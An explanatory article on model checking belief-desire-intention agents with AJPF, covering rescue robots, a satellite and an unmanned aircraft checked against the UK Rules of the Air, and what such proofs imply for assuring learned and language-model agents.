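# What Verified Hand-Written Agent Decision Rules Imply for Assuring Learned and Language-Model Agents

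## Belief-desire-intention agents, model checking and assurance

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses what to do by matching its current beliefs and goals against a library of plans that a programmer wrote. Researchers have built BDI agents to make high-level decisions for satellites, unmanned aircraft and rescue robots, mostly in simulation. Because the library is finite and the inputs are few, a tool called a model checker can examine every decision the program could make and prove statements such as "if the agent believes there is an obstacle ahead, it will try to stop".

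A proof of this kind covers every case rather than a sample, but it concerns only the choices of one small program and assumes a good deal about sensors, motors and the outside world. Many agents now in use have no plan library. They include neural networks trained to steer vehicles and large language models that cancel bookings by calling an airline's software. What proofs about hand-written agents can offer someone who has to vouch for a learned one depends on how each kind of agent chooses and on exactly what the proofs cover.

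### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces the BDI model to Michael Bratman's philosophical account of human beings as planning agents, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later turned into a formal logic and programmers turned into data structures. An agent's *beliefs* are its information about the world, itself and other agents, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its *desires*, which most programming languages call goals, are states of affairs it is meant to bring about, and they may conflict. Its *intentions* are the goals it has adopted and is actively pursuing, and they must be consistent. In practice, an agent pursues an intention by selecting a plan and working through its steps.

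The mental vocabulary sounds grander than the machinery. A belief in a running BDI program is an entry in a list, such as `has_money`. Rao (1996) noted that implemented systems had settled for data structures because reasoning in the full BDI logics was too complex, and proposed a small language with a precise semantics, AgentSpeak(L), to narrow the gap between theory and practice. Gwendolen, the language behind much of the verification work, descends from it. In both, a plan has the form

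`event : guard ← deeds`

The event is usually the arrival of a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs (in Gwendolen, possibly also its goals) that must hold before the agent may use the plan. The deeds are what the agent then does: add or remove beliefs, take on further goals, or request actions from other software. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give a homely example, which comes out in Gwendolen's notation roughly as

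`+!eat : { B has_money, ~B has_food } ← +!go_to_shop, buy_food, +!go_home, eat, +eaten`

Here `+!` adds a goal, `+` alone adds a belief, `B` means "the agent believes" and `~` means "not". When the agent acquires the goal of eating, believes it has money and does not believe it has food, it takes on the goal of getting to the shop. Once there, it buys food, takes on the goal of getting home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. Getting to the shop is a goal, so it needs its own plans, while buying is an action that the agent hands to another subsystem.

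A Gwendolen program runs these plans in a repeating cycle. It takes in new beliefs from perception, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan for it, and executes deeds. Several plans may respond to the same event. When more than one of their guards holds at once, the agent needs a rule for choosing between them, and mistakes tend to occur in this choice.

### The agent above, the control software below

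Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a common layered arrangement in which the agent at the top makes discrete choices, control software in the middle handles continuous quantities such as speed and heading, and the hardware sits underneath. In an unmanned aircraft, once the agent has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there. The agent makes another choice only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. The agent is analysed by formal verification, the control software by mathematics and simulation, and the hardware by trials in real environments.

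*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a satellite system in which the control software works with facts like "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" and the agent works with facts like "a thruster is broken", so a separate component has to convert the first kind into the second. This conversion makes proof feasible by replacing an endless range of sensor readings with a handful of true-or-false inputs. It also moves much of the risk from the agent to the converter, because an agent that reasons perfectly from a false input will still do the wrong thing.

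In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) put a BDI agent in charge of decisions such as choosing the next waypoint, and confine neural networks to narrower jobs such as classifying images. So a verified agent may well get its beliefs from an unverified network.

### Model checking and temporal logic

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, founded model checking in the early 1980s. *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), explains that the method needs a finite graph of a system's possible states and the steps between them, and a logical formula stating what should be true. A search procedure then determines whether the formula holds. If it fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, a specific run that breaks the formula,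 and some engineers use the tools only for these counterexamples. Earlier methods required a person to construct a proof by hand, which worked for small programs but scaled badly.

The formulas come from temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two most used are □, which means "at all future moments" (always), and ◇, which means "at some future moment" (eventually). For example, □¬collision means that no collision ever happens, and □(request → ◇served) means that the system eventually serves every request. For BDI agents the logic also needs operators for the agent's state of mind, such as **B** for "the agent believes" and **I** for "the agent intends". The formula **B** p is true when p follows from the agent's current list of beliefs, which a program can check.

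The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion. A system of *n* components, each with *m* states, may have *m*ⁿ states, and *n* true-or-false inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Clarke and colleagues say that checkers that list every state explicitly can comfortably handle around a million states. Much of the field's work has aimed to handle more, by dropping inessential detail or by storing large sets of states compactly.

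Ordinary model checking examines a simplified model of a program, which may differ from the program itself. *Program* model checking avoids this problem by exploring all the executions of the actual code, but it typically runs much more slowly. AJPF, the checker for Gwendolen programs, works this way.

### Safety and liveness

Properties over time come in two basic kinds. A *safety* property states that something bad never happens, a *liveness* property that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* as a set of executions. Write σᵢ for the first *i* states of an execution σ. Then:

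- *P* is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside *P*, there is some *i* such that σᵢ followed by any continuation whatever is still outside *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite run α has at least one continuation β such that α followed by β is in *P*.

A violation of a safety property therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. No finite run can violate a liveness property, because the required event might still happen. A runtime monitor, a program that watches an agent as it works, can therefore detect a safety violation when it occurs but can never detect a liveness violation. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The vehicle eventually stops" is a liveness property, but "the vehicle stops within two seconds" is a safety property, since any failure is observable after two seconds.

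Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stay in the lane until the exit" combines the safety property "never leave the lane before the exit" with the liveness property "eventually reach the exit". A car that stays parked in the lane satisfies only the safety property.

Dennis and colleagues state both kinds of property in terms of the agent's beliefs rather than facts. They replace □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with □**B**¬bad, and ◇good with ◇**B** good. They gloss □**B**¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but the formula is stronger, because it requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. Using beliefs lets them verify the agent without a model of the real world, but they acknowledge that the resulting guarantees cover only the system's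 decisions, not its external effects.

### Two plans, two inputs, four cases

Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article), gives an example small enough to check by hand. A robot's agent has two plans:

- if you believe there is an obstacle, stop;
- if you believe there is a path, follow it.

Other software turns the sensor data into two true-or-false inputs, *obstacle* and *path*, which the agent takes as beliefs. There are four possible combinations of these inputs. When the agent picks a plan, it sends a command to the control system, which does the stopping or following. The property to verify is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. This can be written as □(**B** obstacle → ◇**A** stop), where **A** means that the agent executes the action.

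| Obstacle? | Path? | Plans whose guard holds | If "stop" has priority | If "follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | neither | property holds | property holds |
| yes | no | stop | stops; property holds | stops; property holds |
| no | yes | follow | follows; property holds | follows; property holds |
| yes | yes | both | stops; property holds | follows; **property fails** |

In the two cases with no obstacle, the property holds trivially because its "if" part is false. In the case with an obstacle and no path, only one plan applies, so priority makes no difference. Whether the property holds therefore depends on the last row, where there is both an obstacle and a path. If the programmer gave "follow" the higher priority, the agent carries on along the path despite believing there is an obstacle, and a model checker would return that run as a counterexample.

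Each plan is correct on its own, and testing the robot with an obstacle, then with a path, then with neither would reveal nothing wrong. Dennis reports that errors like this, where the programmer has not correctly specified what happens when several events coincide, are typical of those the method detects.

Even once the priority is right, the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, because the agent's program determines only whether it tries to. The obstacle detector may miss a glass door, or the brakes may fail.

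The number of cases grows quickly because inputs can change while the program runs, and the checker has to branch again at every step where the agent might receive new ones. Dennis's cruise-control agent has four inputs, which makes sixteen combinations each time the vehicle takes an action. Verifying one property with no restriction on how the inputs arrive took 4,906 states and 32 minutes.

A learned agent has no such list of plans to check against the inputs. Its policy is a mapping from observations to actions, produced by training. In reinforcement learning, training rewards good actions, penalises bad ones and adjusts the policy accordingly. If the policy is a neural network, the result is a large set of numerical weights. The policy is still a definite mathematical function, so one can ask precise questions about it, but it contains no explicit rule such as "if obstacle, stop" and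 no priority to correct. For a language-model agent, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, such as tool calls (structured requests to run a function), which the model generates from a task description and the history so far. Generation is stochastic, so the same request can produce different plans. The set of tools may be finite, like a BDI agent's plan library, but the plans do not exist until the model generates them, and nobody can check them all in advance.

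### Assurance and certification

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has the properties it needs. The workshop report *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) counts verification, compliance with standards and certification among the activities that contribute to it. Certification is the most formal of these. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and describes it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A proof can therefore support an application for certification but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

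Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier may need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, a car may break the speed limit because it had a false belief about the limit or because it judged that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash, and the two cases call for different remedies. A certifier can inspect a BDI agent's beliefs and selected plans, which is an advantage over a set of weights.

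Assurance usually takes the form of an assurance case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides this into claims about what must hold, evidence bearing on those claims, and an argument for why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in use. Proofs and tests both supply evidence, but neither is enough on its own to establish the claim. A proof covers every execution of the program or model examined, provided its stated assumptions hold. Testing runs the real system, including hardware such as brakes, but only in a limited number of cases.

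Suppose a company wants to claim that the robot with two plans will not hit stationary objects in a certain warehouse. Model checking shows that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Trials measure how often the detector misses a pallet and how far the robot travels after a stop command. The company must then show that misses are rare enough, that the robot detects objects from further away than its stopping distance, and that the trials resembled an ordinary working day. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared assumptions and common causes of failure. A dirty lens, for example, would make both the detector and any backup using the same camera fail.

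For agents built on language models, Richard and colleagues find the weakness in the assurance argument. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these rely on assumptions that may not hold for such agents, for instance that the range of behaviour is bounded or that the system in service is the one the testers examined. An agent that picks its own tools and keeps a memory may not be the same system a week later, even if nobody has updated it. Their setting is military, but memory and tool use work the same way in a customer-service agent. They conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about such systems. Narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission or about constraints that software enforces as the agent runs, could still be supported if the methods for them mature.

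The model checker's result about the two plans is a narrow claim of this sort. If a trained network replaces the plans, the warehouse assurance case still includes the detector trials and braking distances, but it no longer explains what the robot does when it believes there is an obstacle. Measurements of the network's choices, a proof about the network itself, or a hand-written rule that overrides it might fill this gap.

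## The case for verifying a hand-written decision-maker

Fisher, Dennis and Webster would avoid this gap by leaving the important decisions to a hand-written agent and proving things about its choices. They do not try to prove that a robot never hits anything. The crucial thing to establish, they argue, is that the agent "never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe". As a formula, for any goal φ and at every moment:

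**B**(φ → ◇bad) → ¬**I** φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

### Choices rather than outcomes

The proof is meant to rule out only collisions that the robot knowingly causes. If a robot drives into a glass door that it didn't believe was there, its information about the world was inadequate, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster would call it "innocent". Its decision-making is at fault if it believed the door was there and drove on anyway.

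Dennis and colleagues verify only the agent's choices, mainly because nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. Even with a finer model, a proof is only as reliable as the model it is about. They add that the assumptions in a detailed simulation are buried deep in its code, where users and even the modellers may not find them. They would rather prove less and write each further assumption into the theorem as a premise. This second argument is probably the better one, because a proof about outcomes has to make the same assumptions somewhere.

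Fisher, Dennis and Webster also compare the agent with a person. People generally accept that someone behaved safely if they considered the information they had and competently chose the safest option they could see. Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume, without further analysis, that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. A model checker can come close to inspecting a small program's intentions in every possible situation, which nobody can do for a pilot.

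An obvious weakness is that an agent with fewer beliefs about consequences satisfies the formula more easily, and one with no beliefs about danger always satisfies it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that someone must also analyse how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are, but they leave that to other methods.

### From a program to a proof

The agent is a Gwendolen program, and an interpreter written in Java carries out its plans. The interpreter was built with the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit that provides the data structures for beliefs, goals and intentions.

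An ordinary Java virtual machine follows a single execution path. Java PathFinder is a modified virtual machine that records each point where execution could branch, follows one branch, and then backtracks to try the others. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) extends it so the checker can also read the agent's data structures and check them against the required property.

Dennis and colleagues define the basic formulas of AJPF's property language as follows, where *f* is a simple fact such as `safe` or, for **A**, an action such as `accelerate`:

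| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| **B** *f* | *f* follows from the agent's current beliefs |
| **G** *f* | *f* is among the agent's goals |
| **I** *f* | *f* is among the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| **A** *f* | the last action to change the environment was *f*, and this agent took it |
| **P** *f* | *f* is a perception that holds in the environment, for example in a simulation |

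A user can combine these with "not", "or" and the temporal operators. But **B** applies only to simple facts, so a user cannot enter the general formula about φ and bad outcomes directly. For each agent, someone has to decide which beliefs amount to danger and write a property about them. For an agent that controls a car's speed, Dennis and colleagues wrote □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe), meaning that the agent accelerates only when it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front. "Never knowingly" is therefore a pattern for writing specifications rather than a single theorem that covers every danger.

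To supply the agent's inputs, Dennis and colleagues read through the code that converts sensor data into beliefs and list every belief it could pass on. They then write a small Java environment that chooses from this list at random each time the agent acts. AJPF treats every random choice as a branching point and follows all the branches, whereas an ordinary run would follow only one. The agent is therefore checked in cases where its actions fail or its inputs make no sense. The car's agent, for instance, must handle beliefs that the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor might well produce.

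Dennis and colleagues keep the search manageable by treating reasoning as instantaneous, so inputs change only when the agent acts. They also often have to leave out some possible inputs. A structured environment, which allows only realistic combinations of inputs, reduces the search further, but someone then has to check that no other combinations occur in the real environment.

An engineer can use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine results about the agent with results about other components. AJPF proves that the agent satisfies φ if the other components satisfy some condition ψ. If the engineer then shows by other means that they do satisfy ψ, φ follows for the combined system.

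The car example shows how easily a gap can arise between verifying control rules and verifying the agent meant to follow them. Loos and colleagues had already used a theorem prover, KeYmaera, to prove that a set of control rules prevents collisions. One rule allows a car to accelerate only when a formula for safe distance holds. AJPF verified that the agent obeys this rule, provided that other software calculates the formula correctly. But the rules also require a moving car to brake whenever the distance is unsafe. The agent has a plan for this, but the property that Dennis and colleagues report checking for the single-lane car covers only acceleration, so an agent that held a steady speed while too close would still satisfy it.

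### The search-and-rescue robot

In the simplest of these examples, a robot searches a collapsed building for a survivor. The building is a grid of nine squares, and the robot's sensor detects a human only in the robot's own square. The robot's goal is to be able to leave. It keeps moving to unchecked squares until it sees a human or believes the whole area is empty. The only input from the environment is whether the robot sees a human.

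AJPF proved this property:

□(**B** can_leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty))

AJPF proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually have believed it was in each of the nine squares.

Neither result means that the robot finds anyone. For that, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

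- the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square;
- the robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there;
- the human stays in one square.

Together with the assumptions about the robot's sensor and movement, AJPF's result implies that the robot will find the survivor. If the robot ever believes it sees a human, the sensor assumption means that they are in the same square, so it has found the survivor. If it never believes this, then by AJPF's result it will at some point believe it is in the survivor's square. By the movement assumption, it really is there, so its sensor makes it believe it sees a human, which is a contradiction. An automatic logic prover confirmed the conclusion for the nine-square grid. The argument fails if the survivor can move, because the two might keep missing each other.

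The robot adds the belief that it is in a new square just *before* it sends the command to move there. The result about visiting all nine squares therefore concerns only the robot's beliefs, and would hold even if the robot could not move. Strictly, the assumption about movement is false during every move. This does no harm in a toy example, but anyone applying the theorem to a real robot would have to notice it.

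Dennis and colleagues then add another robot that lifts rubble. AJPF can check each robot separately, which keeps the search small. The searcher sends a message whenever it believes it has found someone, and after receiving such a message the lifter eventually believes the human is free. So if every message arrives, whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that person is free.

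That works if the lifter concludes, after moving some rubble, that the person is free. A more cautious lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF can prove that this lifter forms the intention to free the person, but not that the sensors will ever report a clear area. To prove that the lifter eventually believes the person is free, Dennis and colleagues must assume that the rubble eventually appears clear.

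### The satellite

The satellite is a more serious test because its programmers did not write the code with verification in mind. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and can contact a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so it has to handle many problems alone. This one must move into position in a formation. It has thrusters along three axes, *x*, *y* and *z*, each with two fuel lines, and if one line bursts the agent can switch to the other.

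Nobody can prove that the satellite always stays on its path. Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide the problem in two. Whether the satellite notices that it has left its path depends on its sensors, and engineers have to establish that separately. What the agent does once it believes it is off the path is a property of the program, and AJPF can check it:

**B** ¬on_path → ◇**I** on_path

The agent will eventually intend to return. Whether it gets there depends on the thrusters.

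For the task of taking up the middle position in a line, Dennis and colleagues obtained these results on a 2.8 GHz laptop:

| What the agent eventually believes | Assumptions | Thrusters that may fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is holding its position | it receives a plan when it asks for one, and carrying out the plan works | none | 33 | 10 s |
| it is holding its position, or it has a broken thruster | planning succeeds | *x*, *y*, *z* | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
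| it is holding its position | planning and carrying out the plan succeed, switching fuel lines works, and no break is beyond repair | *x* only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

The stronger conclusion in the last row needs more assumptions and a narrower set of inputs. Dennis and colleagues wanted to let all three thrusters fail, but the resulting search was too large to set up in a reasonable time. To show that any of these beliefs about the satellite's position is true, an engineer would also have to show that its position sensors are correct.

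Verification showed that the agent lacked plans for certain rapid sequences of events. For example, the agent might learn of another broken thruster after it had already aborted a manoeuvre, or a thruster it had just repaired might break again. The developers had missed these errors when they tested the code in simulation, where a "gremlin" program introduced hardware faults, and on a physical test rig, where they pushed the satellites off course. They added plans for these cases after verification found them.

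Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a bug in which two goals conflicted. Fuel venting from a broken line can knock the satellite off its path, and the agent then has to deal with the thruster, calculate a new path and return. If a message asking it to move to a different position arrived during this process, the agent could try to move to two locations at once. A failed attempt to prove that the agent would always eventually reach its path revealed the bug. The error is the same kind as in the robot with an obstacle and a path, but here a programmer could not find it by filling in a four-row table.

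The developers also checked an agent that assigns positions to four satellites. AJPF proved, for instance, that the agent never believes it has given one satellite two positions in a line. The check explored 1,563 states and took about 11 minutes. The agent's inputs were messages from the other satellites, and Dennis and colleagues took the list of possible messages from those satellites' code. They note that they did not consider corrupted messages or malicious agents.

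### Why the method suits this kind of program

Exhaustive checking is possible because other software reduces readings such as fuel pressure to true-or-false inputs before they reach the agent. The main alternative that Dennis and colleagues discuss is the hybrid automaton, which models continuous physics and discrete decisions together. It can support conclusions about physical behaviour, but in their view it scales badly as decisions become more complicated, and it is usually used to verify a model of the software rather than the software itself.

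Guards and intentions are also explicit. The interpreter stores the belief that a thruster is broken and the intention to return to the path as separate entries, so a formula can refer to them and a checker can look them up. When a property fails, the counterexample shows which beliefs the agent held and which plan it selected, so a programmer can change that plan.

AJPF also runs the program that will control the robot. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that the checking happens before deployment, so it does not slow the agent down in use.

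Finally, the plan library has to stay fixed. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say they had not considered planning or learning in any detail. A library need not be written by hand. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) concerns deriving plans from a logic. AJPF can check plans generated by a program before deployment as usual, but that proof does not cover any plan the agent acquires while operating.

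All this works only while the agent is small. In Luke Muehlhauser's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that the rules stay fairly readable as they multiply but the proof methods do not scale as well, so the aim is to keep the agent as small as possible. He hoped to use 1,000 rules, or even 100, where a system might otherwise need 100,000 network nodes. Separate modules below the agent would do the planning, and the agent would choose between their plans. This is a sensible way to keep the proof manageable, but as more of a system's competence moves into those modules, the proof covers less of what the system does.

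### Faster checkers and the state of the work

AJPF's slowness has encouraged other researchers to translate agent programs into forms that faster model checkers accept. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) cites an earlier test in which checking one property took 65 seconds in SPIN, a widely used model checker, and nine hours in AJPF. But translation brings back the risk that the model differs from the program.

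Yang and Holvoet try to close that gap for vGOAL, a specification language based on the older agent language GOAL. The interpreter that makes a vGOAL agent's decisions also generates the graph of the agent's possible states, and they prove that this graph matches the language's formal semantics. They then pass the graph to an established checker, either NuSMV for yes-or-no properties or Storm for properties with probabilities. Adding probabilities lets a user specify how often an action such as picking up a workpiece succeeds.

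The test case is a warehouse in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station. The smallest version, with one delivery per robot, has 1,799 states and takes less than two minutes to check. A version with three deliveries per robot has 45,743 states and takes more than seven hours. Generating the graph takes up nearly all of that time, so a faster checker only shifts the bottleneck to that step.

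Yang and Holvoet also offer a shortcut. For the seven-hour case, the shortcut checks eleven smaller problems, each with a single robot or a single delivery per robot, in about 25 minutes. Their theorem shows that any error found this way means the specification is faulty, but a clean result does not prove that the full system is correct.

The AJPF work has moved from rescue robots and satellites, to an aircraft agent checked against a few of the Rules of the Air, to physical robots in the laboratory. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a Gwendolen agent to oversee a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. Standard, unverified navigation software drives the robot. The agent monitors the laser scanner and enforces one requirement, that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres.

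Benjumea and colleagues write the requirement in structured English, translate it automatically into temporal logic, and check the agent with AJPF. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, to verify how the agent connects to the rest of the system. They also test the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. Their proof does not cover sensor data processing, the software that carries messages between components, or the safety of the robot as a whole. They recommend the design for bounded, structured places with well-understood hazards.

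This system is better integrated with a real robot than the 2013 work, and every step from the written requirement to the running code can be inspected. But its agent does much less. It decides only when to stop a robot that other software is driving, whereas the satellite's agent decided where to go and how to recover from faults. Benjumea and colleagues say the design could extend to further requirements. They also mention that Gwendolen has relatively few users, while more than 1,250 companies use ROS, the robot software their system runs on.

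### The guarantee, exactly

A successful AJPF check covers every execution of the agent's program in which the inputs come from a stated list and change only when the agent acts. It shows that in each of these executions, if the stated assumptions hold, so does the stated property of the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. For a "never knowingly" property, this means the agent never takes the named action, or adopts the named goal, while holding the beliefs that its specification treats as a sign of danger.

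The guarantee leaves out a good deal:

- **True beliefs.** The agent may believe the way is clear when it is not.
- **Dangers the agent cannot represent.** If no belief stands for thin ice, the agent can drive onto it without violating anything.
- **Results of actions.** The agent requests a stop, and the brakes may fail.
- **Inputs missing from the list.** These include values that the developers left out to save time, as well as corrupted or malicious messages.
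- **Timing.** "Eventually" sets no deadline, and the check ignores how long the agent takes to reason and any change in its inputs meanwhile.
- **Likelihood.** If an assumption holds 98% of the time, the proof does not give the chance of a bad outcome in the remaining 2%.
- **Later changes.** A new or altered plan needs a new check.
- **Other software.** Planners, image classifiers and controllers below the agent need evidence of their own.
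- **The tools.** An error in AJPF itself, or in the Java system that finally runs the agent, could undermine the result.
- **The choice of property.** AJPF checks the formula it receives, which may not express what its author wanted.

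## Checking an unmanned aircraft's decisions against the Rules of the Air

Part of the specification for an aircraft already exists, because pilots in the UK must follow the Rules of the Air, a legal text of around 15,000 words. Certification of an ordinary aircraft assumes a qualified crew, which is no longer possible once software makes the pilot's decisions. Between 2011 and 2014, researchers at the University of Liverpool and Daresbury Laboratory tried to address this by writing some of the rules as formulas and using AJPF to check a BDI agent against them.

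### Three rules and a planted error

In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, started with three rules:

- two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right;
- an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise;
- an aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The researchers chose these rules partly because the two about turning can conflict. They left out rules that mention particular heights and distances, and acknowledged that many others are hard to formalise because they depend on vague notions such as likelihood or another pilot's intention.

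A simple version of the agent, written for the model checker SPIN, took milliseconds to check. A second version, written in Gwendolen with 44 plans, took minutes or hours, but it could represent what the agent believes about another pilot's intentions.

To test the method, they planted an error in the Gwendolen version. The agent should give priority to avoiding an approaching object when its navigation software also requests a change of heading. With the error, it acted on both, so it would start turning right to avoid the object and then turn left to navigate. AJPF found the error, which is the same kind of mistake as in the robot that believes there is both an obstacle and a path.

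Webster and colleagues next made the agent behave more like a good pilot. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, so the agent would make a collision more likely by turning right. The new agent turns left in that case, which breaks the head-on rule as written. They therefore replaced the formula with three, all of which AJPF verified. These cover an intruder that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown.

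The researchers argue that there is no real conflict, because regulators expect pilots to depart from the strict rules when safety requires it. This is reasonable, but it means they changed the specification to suit the agent. The new formulas depend on their judgement of what a pilot would do, and a regulator would have to agree with that judgement.

### The simulated aircraft

In 2014, Webster, Cameron and colleagues published the fullest of the studies, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. It describes VEC123, an unmanned aircraft that exists only in a flight simulator. A Gwendolen agent called the Executive takes the aircraft through eleven phases of flight, from waiting at the airport ramp to taxiing at its destination. One of these phases is "emergency avoid". A separate flight control system works out how to adjust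 the engine and control surfaces.

The Executive gets its information from seven subsystems:

| Subsystem | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control | instructions and clearances |
| Detect-and-avoid sensor | alerts about nearby aircraft |
| Environment | weather, closed airspace and other notices |
| Fuel | the fuel level |
| Navigation | the aircraft's position |
| Planner | detailed routes |
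| Vehicle | the aircraft's health and its phase of flight |

The Executive polls these subsystems, checking each in turn for new information. This prevents them from flooding it with messages and reduces the number of states that AJPF has to explore.

Webster and colleagues assume in their proofs that the sensors are always accurate. They also assume that a remote pilot can take control at any time, although the program they check does not include one.

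### Twenty-three properties

Eight of the properties come from the Rules of the Air. The other fifteen concern airmanship, which is what a competent pilot does beyond following the written rules. The researchers derived these fifteen from interviews with experts. The table shows two of the rules beside their formulas, with the names shortened.

| Rule | Formula | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
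| Two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right | □(**B** intruder → ◇**B** emergency_avoid) | The sensor detects the intruder, the Planner produces a route to the right, and the flight controls follow it |
| An aircraft must not taxi without permission | □(**B** taxiing → **B** taxi_clearance) | The Planner produces only routes that have clearance, and the flight controls carry them out correctly |

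The taxi formula stays close to its rule. Two similar formulas cover lining up on the runway and taking off.

The head-on formula contains nothing about turning right. When the Executive believes there is an intruder, it only switches to the emergency-avoid phase. The Planner then calculates a route, which Webster and colleagues assume goes to the right and around the other aircraft. The 2011 formula did require the agent to believe that its direction was to the right. Leaving the turn to the Planner may well be better engineering, but the proof no longer covers the one action that the rule demands.

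The same formula represents two other rules. One makes the commander responsible for taking all possible measures to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. The other forbids flying so close to another aircraft that there is a danger of collision. Webster and colleagues argue that the Executive can only respond to an intruder by changing phase, so doing that amounts to taking all possible measures. For the second rule, they assume that the sensor detects every intruder and that the Planner's routes always avoid other aircraft. This is a fair translation given the design, but it means that an agent with fewer options satisfies "all possible measures" more easily.

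Because "eventually" sets no deadline, an Executive that switched phase too late to avoid the intruder would still satisfy the head-on formula. Webster and colleagues note that their logic cannot easily express some timing rules, such as the requirement to clear the landing area as soon as possible, and suggest using model checkers that handle real-time limits.

A formula can also be stricter than the rule it translates. In certain conditions, one rule forbids an aircraft to set off if it cannot contact its destination by radio and the forecast there is bad. Under the formula, an Executive that believes these conditions hold while waiting at the ramp must stay there forever, even if the forecast improves.

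Seven of the airmanship properties concern polling. For instance, "Pay attention to fuel levels" becomes □◇**B** polled(fuel), which means that the Executive will repeatedly come to believe that it has asked about fuel. The property does not cover what the Executive does with the answer. Three more properties require the Executive to have a belief about the fuel level when it orders the start of taxiing, cruising or the approach to land, but they do not require the fuel to be sufficient.

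A property about closed airspace covers much more of a decision. When the Executive is notified of a closure on its route, it must eventually request a diversion from the Planner, receive one and order the aircraft to follow it. Meeting this requirement still depends on the Planner returning a valid route.

Two properties about the whole mission require the Executive to keep the goal of completing it until it believes the mission is complete, and then to eventually drop that goal. A human pilot would not need to be told to drop the goal after completing a flight, but as Webster and colleagues point out, such things are not obvious for a program. They also acknowledge that the first property may be too strict, because it does not let the Executive give up on an impossible mission.

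### The 500-foot rule

One of the low-flying rules in the Rules of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The researchers assume that aircraft should keep at least this distance from each other throughout a flight, not only when flying low.

The simpler formula for the rule requires the Executive to eventually enter the emergency-avoid phase if the sensor raises a 500-foot alert during flight. This avoids measuring distance. Whether the aircraft keeps 500 feet away depends on speeds, headings and turns. The environment that AJPF normally uses for this agent contains none of these, only messages such as "an aircraft is approaching".

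In 2012, Webster, Cameron and colleagues built an environment with simple physics for *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*. The unmanned aircraft, VEC123, cruises in a straight line while an intruder flies directly towards it at the same constant altitude and never changes course. When the intruder comes within 20,000 feet, the sensor alerts the Executive, which orders the avoidance manoeuvre, and VEC123 turns right. Once the intruder is out of range, the Executive returns to cruising and VEC123 turns left to resume its route. The researchers reduced the Executive to the plans it needs for this encounter.

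The property is □¬**B** separation_unsafe, which means that the Executive never believes "separation unsafe". The environment gives the Executive this belief exactly when the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, so within the model the property means that the aircraft always stay at least 500 feet apart.

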